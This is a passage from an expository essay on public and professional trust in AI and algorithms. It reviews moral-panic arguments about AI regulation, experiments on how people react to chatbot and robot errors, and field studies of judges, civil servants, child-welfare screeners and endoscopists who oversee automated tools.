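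Goode and Ben-Yehuda reply that disproportion is sometimes evident even when nobody knows the exact size of a risk. Campaigners may inflate or invent figures. The public may worry far more about one danger than about an equally harmful one, or its worry may rise sharply while the harm stays the same. In 1989, for example, an American environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. Kuran and Sunstein report that the Environmental Protection Agency's own estimate was one in 111,000, and later one in 250,000. They note that other writers defended even this alarm as based on sound science.

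This reply works for claims about what an existing system did or how its maker trained it, because people can check them. It fails for the forecast that future systems will escape human control. There is no record of such accidents that could show whether the fear is too large or too small, so calling it a panic assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

### "Panic" as an argument against regulation

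Opponents of new AI rules have still used the term "moral panic". In November 2023, as governments gathered for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, likened fears about AI to earlier moral panics over video games, radio and the bicycle. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports that Clegg also recalled predictions from ten years earlier that automation would eliminate truck drivers by 2023, when the United States had a shortage of them.

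The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had made the argument at greater length that year. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) describe a cycle in which fear of a technology rises, peaks and then declines as people get used to it. They place generative AI, which produces text, images and music, in the rising stage, and advise lawmakers to pause any new rules aimed at it until the hysteria has passed.

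Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence before legislating. Grady and Castro collect newspaper reports from the 1920s that blamed jazz for suicide and murder, and a physician's claim that the jazz age caused tooth decay. They also describe an advocacy group's claim that Microsoft had trained a speech generator by secretly listening to people's video calls. The company had used a public collection of recordings, so a law based on that claim would have been a bad one.

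Past fears that faded are a weaker reason to wait. Other fears about technology proved correct, and we can't tell how often fears fade from a list of only those that did. Leaded gasoline was a highly toxic pollutant, and the United States was right to ban it. A foolish fear can also accompany a sound complaint. Grady and Castro mention that the composer John Philip Sousa, who warned in 1906 that recorded music would ruin singing, also raised a legitimate question about whether recordings violated composers' rights. A government that waited for the panic over recorded music to pass would have put off that question too.

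Each side has also questioned the other's motives. Clegg worked for a company that develops AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, suggested that some large companies that warn about AI would rather not compete with freely available models. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Such motives are a reason to check people's claims, but they don't show how dangerous AI is.

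### What the theories predict for AI

If information cascades drive the use of AI, organizations that decide late should mostly copy earlier ones, even when their own tests favor the opposite choice. A system that thousands of firms have adopted should be about as easy to discredit as one that a few dozen have adopted. Evidence that firms follow their own test results would count against the theory, as would evidence that adoption gets harder to reverse as it spreads. Adoption would become harder to reverse if firms stayed with a chatbot because their clients and partners used it too. The theory also implies that publishing test results as well as decisions should make mistaken swings rarer.

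An availability cascade should spread through a population in sequence, as people hear of an AI failure and alarm others. Kuran and Sunstein exclude cases in which millions of people react to the same event at once and independently. Comparing what people say publicly with what they say anonymously can test the reputational part of their theory. During a scare, officials should sound more alarmed in speeches than in a confidential survey. Employees at a company enthusiastic about AI should sound more confident in meetings than in such a survey. If the public and private answers match, social pressure is not spreading the belief.

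If worry about AI is a moral panic, it should rise suddenly and then subside even though the systems have become no safer. Worry that grows steadily for years, or that falls only after real improvements, would not fit this pattern. Grady and Castro also expect fear to decline with familiarity, which would be wrong if people who use AI every day grew more worried from one year to the next. In Orben's cycle, politicians hand the question to researchers, who make little use of lessons from earlier technologies, and attention moves on before they finish. Governments that pass substantial AI laws while the research is still unsettled would depart from the cycle at its second stage.

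## Experiments: how users respond to errors, and how one failure colours views of all AI

A scare or a craze about AI is made up of many individual reactions, which psychologists have studied by showing people a machine's mistakes and recording what they do next. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported the best-known result, algorithm aversion, in 2015. People who see an algorithm err abandon it more readily than they would abandon a person who erred. According to *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, people have no clear preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they don't know how well either performs, and they come to prefer the human only after bad advice.

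By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people making numerical estimates relied more on an algorithm's advice than on a person's, a tendency researchers call algorithm appreciation. The two results are compatible if people often begin with a good opinion of algorithms and then react strongly when one fails.

A failure doesn't always reduce trust for long. In one driving-simulator experiment, 16 people rode in an automated car that malfunctioned mid-drive and pulled over safely. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, but returned to 5.74 after the car overtook one more vehicle without trouble. By the end of the drive, their trust was about the same as that of 15 people whose car had never failed. In a second experiment, trust hardly fell among drivers who had learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and had already experienced one in practice.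 The fault was mild in both experiments, and the safe stop may have reassured people.

### Five conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot, unlike a car's software, can argue for its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to such an adviser over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher or smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their minds.

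In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. During the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant in two of them and disagreed in the other two, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, which researchers call ground-truth feedback, and others never did.

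The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participants unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participants unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participants sure | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
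| 3: AI, participants sure | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI, participants sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: Human, participants sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. People who received feedback followed a reliable adviser more often than an unreliable one, but those who received none followed an adviser equally often whether it had been right or wrong four times in a row.

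The two experiments took place at different times, so the groups might have differed in some other way. The third experiment ruled this out by assigning feedback at random. It also made participants harder to persuade. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the always-right adviser still changed 67% of participants' minds, while the always-wrong one changed 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

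The 67% therefore represents people who gave up a correct answer because an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them to. Their decision was more reasonable than it sounds, because the feedback had just shown them that they had been confidently wrong about two of the first four questions and that the adviser had been right about all four. Across the experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so an adviser with a perfect record was often a better guide than a participant's own certainty. But this also means that feedback can't protect people from a good system's rare mistakes. Participants learned from it to ignore a bad adviser and to defer to a good one, even on the one occasion when the good one was wrong.

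Participants who did get feedback also learned less from it than they could have. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of people followed the always-wrong adviser on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The same participants rated that adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, which means many relied on a source they did not trust.

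People without feedback did notice some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, participants who disagreed with an always-right adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 53% for an always-wrong one. But rejecting a bad answer did not make them warier of the next. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This is perhaps the most worrying result of the four experiments for an overseer. A lawyer could reject a dubious ruling every week and still accept the next one just as readily, because nobody had confirmed that the earlier ones were false.

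Outside the laboratory, people also learn less often whether an AI's answer was correct. They mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may come late and depend on much else. A question about history or politics may never get a definitive answer.

### Whether trust starts high, and how AI compares with people

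Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used the newer GPT-5, the AI changed people's minds in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in language models and lose it when they see evidence of errors, rather than building it gradually.

The evidence that people lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they don't gain it. In the first experiment, the always-right adviser's success rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. In the fourth experiment, the main test showed no clear rise, but a comparison that balanced true and false claims showed an increase from 74% to 90%. But reliance that starts this high can't rise much further.

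The fourth experiment also compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants the researchers had likewise told which answer to defend. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The researchers did not tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognized it as an AI.

A bad record also hurt the AI more than it hurt human advisers, which agrees in one respect with algorithm aversion. After being wrong in half of the first four conversations, the AI changed 55% of participants' minds in the fifth, down from 74% in the first. Human advisers with the same record went from 50% to 45%. But participants did not abandon the AI, which was still at least as persuasive as a human adviser who had been right every time.

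The comparison measures more than trust, since part of the AI's lead surely came from better arguments. The human advisers often had to argue against what they believed, some had little idea why the answer they were defending was correct, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The third experiment also suggests that arguments mattered. Some of its participants received only a one-line hint with no argument. With feedback, 25% followed the hint from an always-right assistant and 6% followed it from an always-wrong one, far fewer than followed the same advice in conversation. They still adjusted to the assistant's record, so people don't need a long conversation to learn whether a source is reliable, as long as someone tells them the right answers.

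The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used English-speaking American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people without feedback don't adjust comes entirely from students. None of the participants earned anything extra for correct answers, and people with money or a reputation at stake might have been more careful. Knowledge alone might not have helped them, since participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to mislead.

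### A robot's apology and a chatbot's inventions

People's trust in a machine can also change within minutes as they watch it work. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 30 students at Virginia Tech built a small wall of foam bricks with a four-legged robot that fetched materials. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100. It averaged 65.3 after they read a description of the robot, and 76.5 after the robot made a delivery and displayed a happy face. The researchers then had the robot fail, and trust fell to 57.0. After the robot showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance, trust rose to 65.6. Trust followed the same pattern in another task, in which the robot counted the remaining bricks. It averaged 74.2 after success, 54.1 after failure and 61.8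 after the apology.

A fall of almost 20 points after one mistake may not be an overreaction, because the students had seen the robot succeed only once. A running tally that gives successes and failures equal weight, fitted to the first two ratings, predicts a fall to 57.8, very close to the actual rating. Large, quick changes in trust during a short experiment therefore mostly show that participants had little evidence to judge by, and don't imply that someone with years of experience would react as strongly.

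The recovery is harder to justify, because the robot had apologized but hadn't yet done anything better. The students seem to have been partly aware of this. After the apology in the delivery task, their ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was rose back to the high 70s, but their ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. Since every student received the apology, the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. A measure of overall trust would still have shown a substantial recovery, so a company that apologizes well after a failure may regain some trust before it has fixed the fault.

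Outside the laboratory, many users say that errors hardly affected their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 187 language model users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked how hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that such models produce, had affected users' trust. Nearly half (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

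The 49% probably includes people in different situations. Most users in the survey (82%) already knew that language models hallucinate, and someone who expects some errors has no reason to lose trust after seeing one. Others may never have noticed an error, as 18% of users reported no experience of hallucinations and another 14% were unsure. About one in nine described adjusting their trust to the stakes of the task, as calibrated trust requires. One of them trusted the information completely when a mistake would do no harm, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct.

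Some of the significant losses of trust began during the survey itself, when users first learned about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire. One user, who had relied on ChatGPT to summarize many texts, now wondered about giving it up altogether. The model had not changed, but this user had probably trusted it too much before, so the loss may have been a correction. The survey can't establish how common such corrections are, because participants were recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email, and they reported changes in their trust from memory instead of having it measured before and after.

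### From one failed system to all the others

The user who lost faith in every summary after seeing a single example was judging only one product. An AI failure could damage trust much more widely if people also treat it as evidence about other products. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference and studied it in 13 experiments with a total of 3,724 participants.

Most of the experiments had the same design. Participants read a news story about a government decision that had gone wrong, and the researchers varied only whether an algorithm or a person had made it. One story used a real case from Arkansas, where an algorithm cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the participants read that a person had made the cut. All participants then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong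 calculations for the state of Kentucky, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

Participants who had read about the algorithm were more pessimistic, with an average rating of 5.32 against 4.84 for those who had read about the person. The difference was similar in a sample that matched the American population by age, sex and ethnicity (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in computing and high technology (5.30 against 4.78). It was modest in all three experiments, at about 0.35 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who had read about the algorithm would be more pessimistic than a randomly chosen one who had read about the person about 60% of the time. In later experiments the difference ranged from about 0.3 to 1 standard deviation.

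Longoni and colleagues explain the effect by how alike people think algorithms are. We have met many different people, so we infer little about one official from another's carelessness, but algorithms seem more interchangeable. In an experiment, 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do such work at 5.60 out of 7 and the similarity of human officials at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in their predictions. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference.

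In the next experiment the researchers tried to change the belief itself. They told some participants that different states rely on different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. The predicted chance of failure for another algorithm then fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The instruction was strong, almost a direct request not to generalize. Still, if participants had simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard, this information should not have lowered their predictions.

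The effect went beyond predictions. People who read about a failed algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits, family assistance or consumer protection if an algorithm handled their claim. A fault in one agency's software also reduced trust in another agency that had done nothing wrong. In an experiment about police departments that monitor child abuse, participants read that a department in Pennsylvania had failed and then rated their trust in one in Rhode Island. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 if both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 if both used a person.

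However, none of the ten main experiments included a group that read about no failure. They show that people expect more trouble from a second algorithm than from a second official, but not how much of that expectation the news story caused. Some participants may already have doubted government algorithms. In several of the experiments, the researchers reduced this problem by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate, and the difference remained.

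A single official may also be the wrong comparison. A state's algorithm can make the same mistake in thousands of cases, so it is more like a whole office than a single official. Longoni and colleagues partly tested this by comparing a failed algorithm with a failed person and a failed company brand. Participants expected failure more from another algorithm (5.14) than from another person (4.46) or brand (4.21). This makes it less likely that the effect comes only from comparing a large system with a single official.

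### What the promise of human oversight does

In one experiment, the effect disappeared when a person made the final decision. Two groups read that an algorithm in Michigan had miscalculated disability benefits, then rated the chance of wrong calculations in Ohio. The group told that an Ohio algorithm would make the final decision itself rated the chance at 5.39. The group told that the algorithm would only make a first calculation and a person would decide rated it at 4.30. This was no higher than the 4.60 that a third group gave for a person working alone after another person had failed.

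Longoni and colleagues argue that people no longer see the combination of human and machine as just another algorithm. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the mistakes. On either reading, the promise of oversight was enough to restore confidence, even though participants did not know whether the official in Ohio had the time, skill or authority to overrule the machine.

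This means human oversight steadies public trust, but at some risk. The public's confidence is justified if the overseer catches errors. But announcing oversight produces the same confidence even when the overseer approves whatever appears on the screen, and people then trust a system that is no safer than the one that failed. The agency would also have more to lose when the next failure came to light, because it had promised that someone was checking.

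### Inferring too much from a silly mistake

People also generalize from one task to another within a single system, as they do with each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* explains that we form beliefs about what other people do and don't know as we interact with them. For example, we wouldn't ask a colleague who can't do simple addition to do the accounts.

This habit can mislead when applied to AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. They used the August 2023 version, which was far weaker than today's models. It answered 82% correctly, more than the average adult, but how hard people found a question was almost unrelated to whether ChatGPT got it right. It failed about a fifth of the easy questions and about the same share of the hard ones.

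Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular questions, and 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen human would. For every extra 10 percentage points of people who failed a question, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of a correct answer by about 6.5 points for a human and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They partly allowed for the difference between people and machines, but still expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find hard. Seeing ChatGPT fail lowered their confidence in it more if most people could answer the question, and seeing it succeed raised their confidence more if the question was hard. People's opinions of the same AI could therefore differ widely depending on which of its answers they happened to see.

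A person who reasons this way tends to accept or reject a system as a whole. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of both correctly. The best policy was to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, this gives 72% correct answers, compared with 66% from always using the AI and about 50% from never using it.

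How the AI looked affected what people learned. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When the same AI was presented as a neutral "black box", 15% did so, and 73% found the best policy, compared with 55% in the first group. The groups were small, with fewer than 60 people each. Still, even after 60 rounds of immediate feedback, far more than in Jones and colleagues' experiments, many participants didn't learn that the AI was better at one kind of question and worse at the other.

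Dreyfuss and Raux also applied this reasoning to a technology that keeps improving. In their mathematical model, people adopt it later than they should because its silly mistakes put them off. Once they adopt it, they use it even for tasks that humans do better. Their error thus changes from disuse to overreliance, although the technology has improved only gradually. Few other accounts predict such a swing without any news story, campaign or change of fashion.

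Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment on how people react to strange mistakes by Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real exchanges in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some of the mistakes were understandable and others were odd. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Answering with where in the car to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, and answering with advice about baby food would be a bizarre one.

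Participants' trust fell 75% more after odd answers than after understandable mistakes, even though other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. When they could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen odd answers. Only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second went on to use it.

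Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as mistaken, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful. The participants couldn't have known that, because the experiment showed them only failures. In some settings, an odd mistake might also be a good reason to trust an AI less, because a human overseer can look out for understandable mistakes but can't easily prepare for ones that no person would make. The experiment establishes that people judge an AI partly by how human its mistakes are, which is a poor guide to how often it makes them.

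People generalize selectively from an AI's performance. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan in which people used a language model's performance in mathematics to predict its performance in physics, but not in literature. That would be sensible if the model's abilities were grouped like a person's, but the research found that people's predictions could be inaccurate, especially for larger models.

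### When it is reasonable to generalize

Longoni and colleagues argue that generalizing from one government algorithm to another is unwarranted, because agencies either build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. This argument is weaker for chatbots. Many products with different names and owners run on the same few underlying models, and a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it.

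How much to infer depends on how likely it is that the fault lies in something that both products share. Suppose a law firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot has a serious fault, and then reads that a different product has that fault. If the fault lies in a shared part, the firm's chatbot has it too. If not, the news changes nothing. The new probability is

chance of the fault = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 10%

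where *s* is the chance that the fault lies in a shared part. If both products use the same model and the model is the probable culprit, *s* might be 90%, and the chance that the firm's chatbot is faulty rises to 91%. If the products have different makers and *s* is only 10%, it rises to 19%. A firm that suspends its chatbot at once has good grounds in the first case and poor ones in the second, though a quick test of its own product would be worthwhile in both.

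Two AI systems built on the same model do not necessarily share the same faults. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.5 was always right for one group of participants and always wrong for another because the researchers had given it different instructions. A company can also make a good model give wrong answers by instructing it badly or connecting it to an outdated database. Conversely, two unrelated models may both invent court rulings because their makers trained them in similar ways. So someone who hears of a failure needs to know its cause before deciding which other systems might share it.

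Users have difficulty working out why an AI system gave wrong answers. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback could tell that the always-wrong adviser was wrong most of the time, but they thought it about as likely that its errors were unintentional as that someone had instructed it to mislead them. An unintentional error by a model might recur in other products that use the model, whereas an instruction to mislead would concern only the company that wrote it. If the companies involved publish which model a product runs on and what went wrong, people can generalize as far as the evidence warrants and no further.

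### What short tasks leave out

In most of these experiments, people had to judge an AI without being able to check its output. Jones and colleagues even excluded participants who admitted to looking up answers, which was necessary to measure how persuasive the adviser was. But an overseer's job includes looking things up. The finding that people without feedback follow a bad adviser applies to institutions that do no checks. It doesn't show what happens when an institution checks a sample of outputs and tells its staff the results, which would give them the feedback that participants lacked.

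An institution can also pool the experience of many users, which no single participant in an experiment has. Suppose 200 employees each use a chatbot 50 times and it makes a serious error in 1% of its answers. About 60% of them will meet no error at all, and many of the others will meet just one. Judging only from their own experience, some would trust the tool too much and others might give it up. Their combined records would cover 10,000 answers and about 100 errors, enough to estimate the error rate closely. Experiments on individuals can't show whether an organization will combine those records.

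Institutional decisions also involve more people and take longer. A participant who loses trust can stop following the adviser in the next conversation, while an agency may have a contract, a budget and staff who depend on the system. Those ties could keep the agency from abandoning a system over a brief run of errors, or keep it using one that it should have dropped. Decision-makers may also have to defend their choice to a minister, a court or the press, and one well-publicized failure may influence them more than many successes that drew no attention.

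The longest robot session lasted two hours, and Jones and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after each conversation. These experiments do not show whether lost trust returns within a few days, or whether an official who distrusts a tool will write a ban in that time.

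## Studies of officials and professionals who oversee AI at work

Judges, doctors and caseworkers who use AI have training and responsibilities that the volunteers in most experiments lack. This could make their trust steadier, but a heavy caseload could leave them little time to check the AI's output.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews earlier research on such overseers and reports mistakes both in following algorithmic advice and in departing from it. Police officers followed incorrect advice even when their task was to oversee the algorithm and no rule required them to follow it. American judges regularly departed from algorithmic advice, typically for the worse. These findings don't show a swing in trust, because the police and the judges were different people using different tools. Detecting a swing requires observing similar overseers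 at different times, which few studies have done.

### Dutch civil servants after the childcare-benefits scandal

In the years before 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It often demanded that they repay all their benefits over a small paperwork mistake, and many families fell deep into debt. The authority used an algorithm to choose which applications its staff should examine, and the algorithm treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The strict repayment rules also caused much of the harm. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

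Shortly afterward, the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how 1,345 Dutch civil servants responded to algorithmic advice. This was the last of three experiments they published in 2023, and the first two had 605 and 904 participants who were not civil servants. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

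Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias, measured as following the algorithm more readily than the expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. They found no significant difference in any of the three experiments. They also tested for "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

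Their explanation is plausible, but the third experiment can't confirm it, because it differed from the second in both timing and participants, and nobody had given civil servants the same test before the scandal. Civil servants may always have been less prone to selective adherence than other people. Or they may have been more careful in a survey about a sensitive subject than they were at work.

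The scandal can't explain why the civil servants showed no automation bias, because the participants in the earlier experiments hadn't shown any either. The results also don't suggest that officials had turned against algorithms, because they didn't follow the algorithm less than the human expert. But a single imaginary decision is weak evidence about habits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that automation bias could become more common as officials get used to working with AI. Their test would also have missed officials who gave too much weight to both the algorithm and the expert.

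### Kentucky judges and their return to old habits

A much longer record comes from Kentucky's courts, where judges used a simple scoring system that predates today's AI. The score indicates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. A 2011 law required judges to consider it when deciding whether to release a defendant. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases to examine the law's effects.

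Judges significantly changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. Both changes shrank over the following years as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased, so the return wasn't necessarily a mistake.

The sudden change in Kentucky came from a new legal duty, so it doesn't show that judges suddenly began to trust the score. The change then gradually faded, but that doesn't show that they lost trust in the score, since a judge can believe that a defendant is low-risk and still think the remaining risk is too high.

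One reason for the drift may be that Kentucky's trial judges have to win elections to keep their jobs. The American Constitution Society (2018) points this out when discussing risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia, and adds that judges respond to incentives. An elected judge could lose votes over a released defendant who commits a serious crime, but probably not over a jailed one who would have behaved well.

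The feedback judges get on their decisions may have pushed them the same way. A judge may hear that a released defendant has committed a crime, but can never find out that a jailed defendant would have come back to court. This resembles the hot stove effect, because a judge who is too cautious doesn't see the evidence that would correct the mistake. Telling these explanations apart would require data on what each judge learned about the defendants they released.

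Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges. In *Judging Risk*, the legal scholar Brandon Garrett and the psychologist John Monahan found that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely and that judges were divided over using it in sentencing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. In pretrial hearings, these judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny.

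A judge who cites a score only when it supports a decision already made isn't relying on it. Judges could therefore cite scores more or less often as political pressure changes, even if their trust in the scores stays the same. The interviews explain why judges used the scores, but they don't measure how often judges did so or whether the practice changed over time.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

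Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is a rare case in which overseers unknowingly worked with a faulty system. The county's screeners take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that rates the risk in each case from 1 to 20. The tool flagged a case for investigation if it scored the risk that a child would have to be removed from home at 18 or more, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged case.

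The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some cases' scores wrong, usually by a small amount. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

Screeners did change their behavior when the county introduced the tool. They went from investigating 58% of the cases that deserved a flag to investigating 71%. The rise was sharp and lasted until the data ended 17 months later. The share of all calls investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it had staff for.

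But the screeners didn't always follow the tool. They investigated 66% of the cases it flagged, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than mistaken flags. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that this was good judgment, since more than half of the families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

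Screeners did less well when a score was too high. Outside the highest range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected for the error, and screeners still investigated more than half of the families flagged by mistake. Some of those cases may have fallen just short of the threshold, so investigating them was not always an error. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because some of their differences from the original scores arose when the county's information about a family changed as the case developed.

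The screeners had advantages that many overseers lack. They could hear the caller's account and look up the county's original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The screeners didn't know about the fault, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to learning of it. It does show that they were still thinking for themselves after more than a year of routine use. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the score was only one consideration. A screener might believe a high score and still dismiss the call because the county had investigated the same family a month earlier.

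### Loss of vigilance and loss of skill

Routine use of AI can make overseers less vigilant, so that they miss errors they could still find by looking carefully. It can also erode their skill, so that they can't find the errors even when they look. A lawyer who has stopped checking the rulings a chatbot cites can start again tomorrow, but one who has forgotten how to search for precedents needs retraining. Taking the AI away helps to tell the two problems apart, because vigilance should return sooner than skill.

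Researchers have tried this with colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI can scan the video and mark possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. A standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one precancerous growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

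The researchers told The Hospitalist that each of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decrease was larger at centers that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. The larger decrease could also be partly a statistical effect, since a center that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

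Other causes of the fall are possible too, because the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients to AI at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions the season, changes over time and differences between patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also advised caution about concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

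A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a lasting loss. It followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also took part in the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the percentages in the table aren't directly comparable between the two countries.

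| Study and doctors | Without AI, before its introduction | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped, neither group's results differed significantly from where they had started. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two did about the same.

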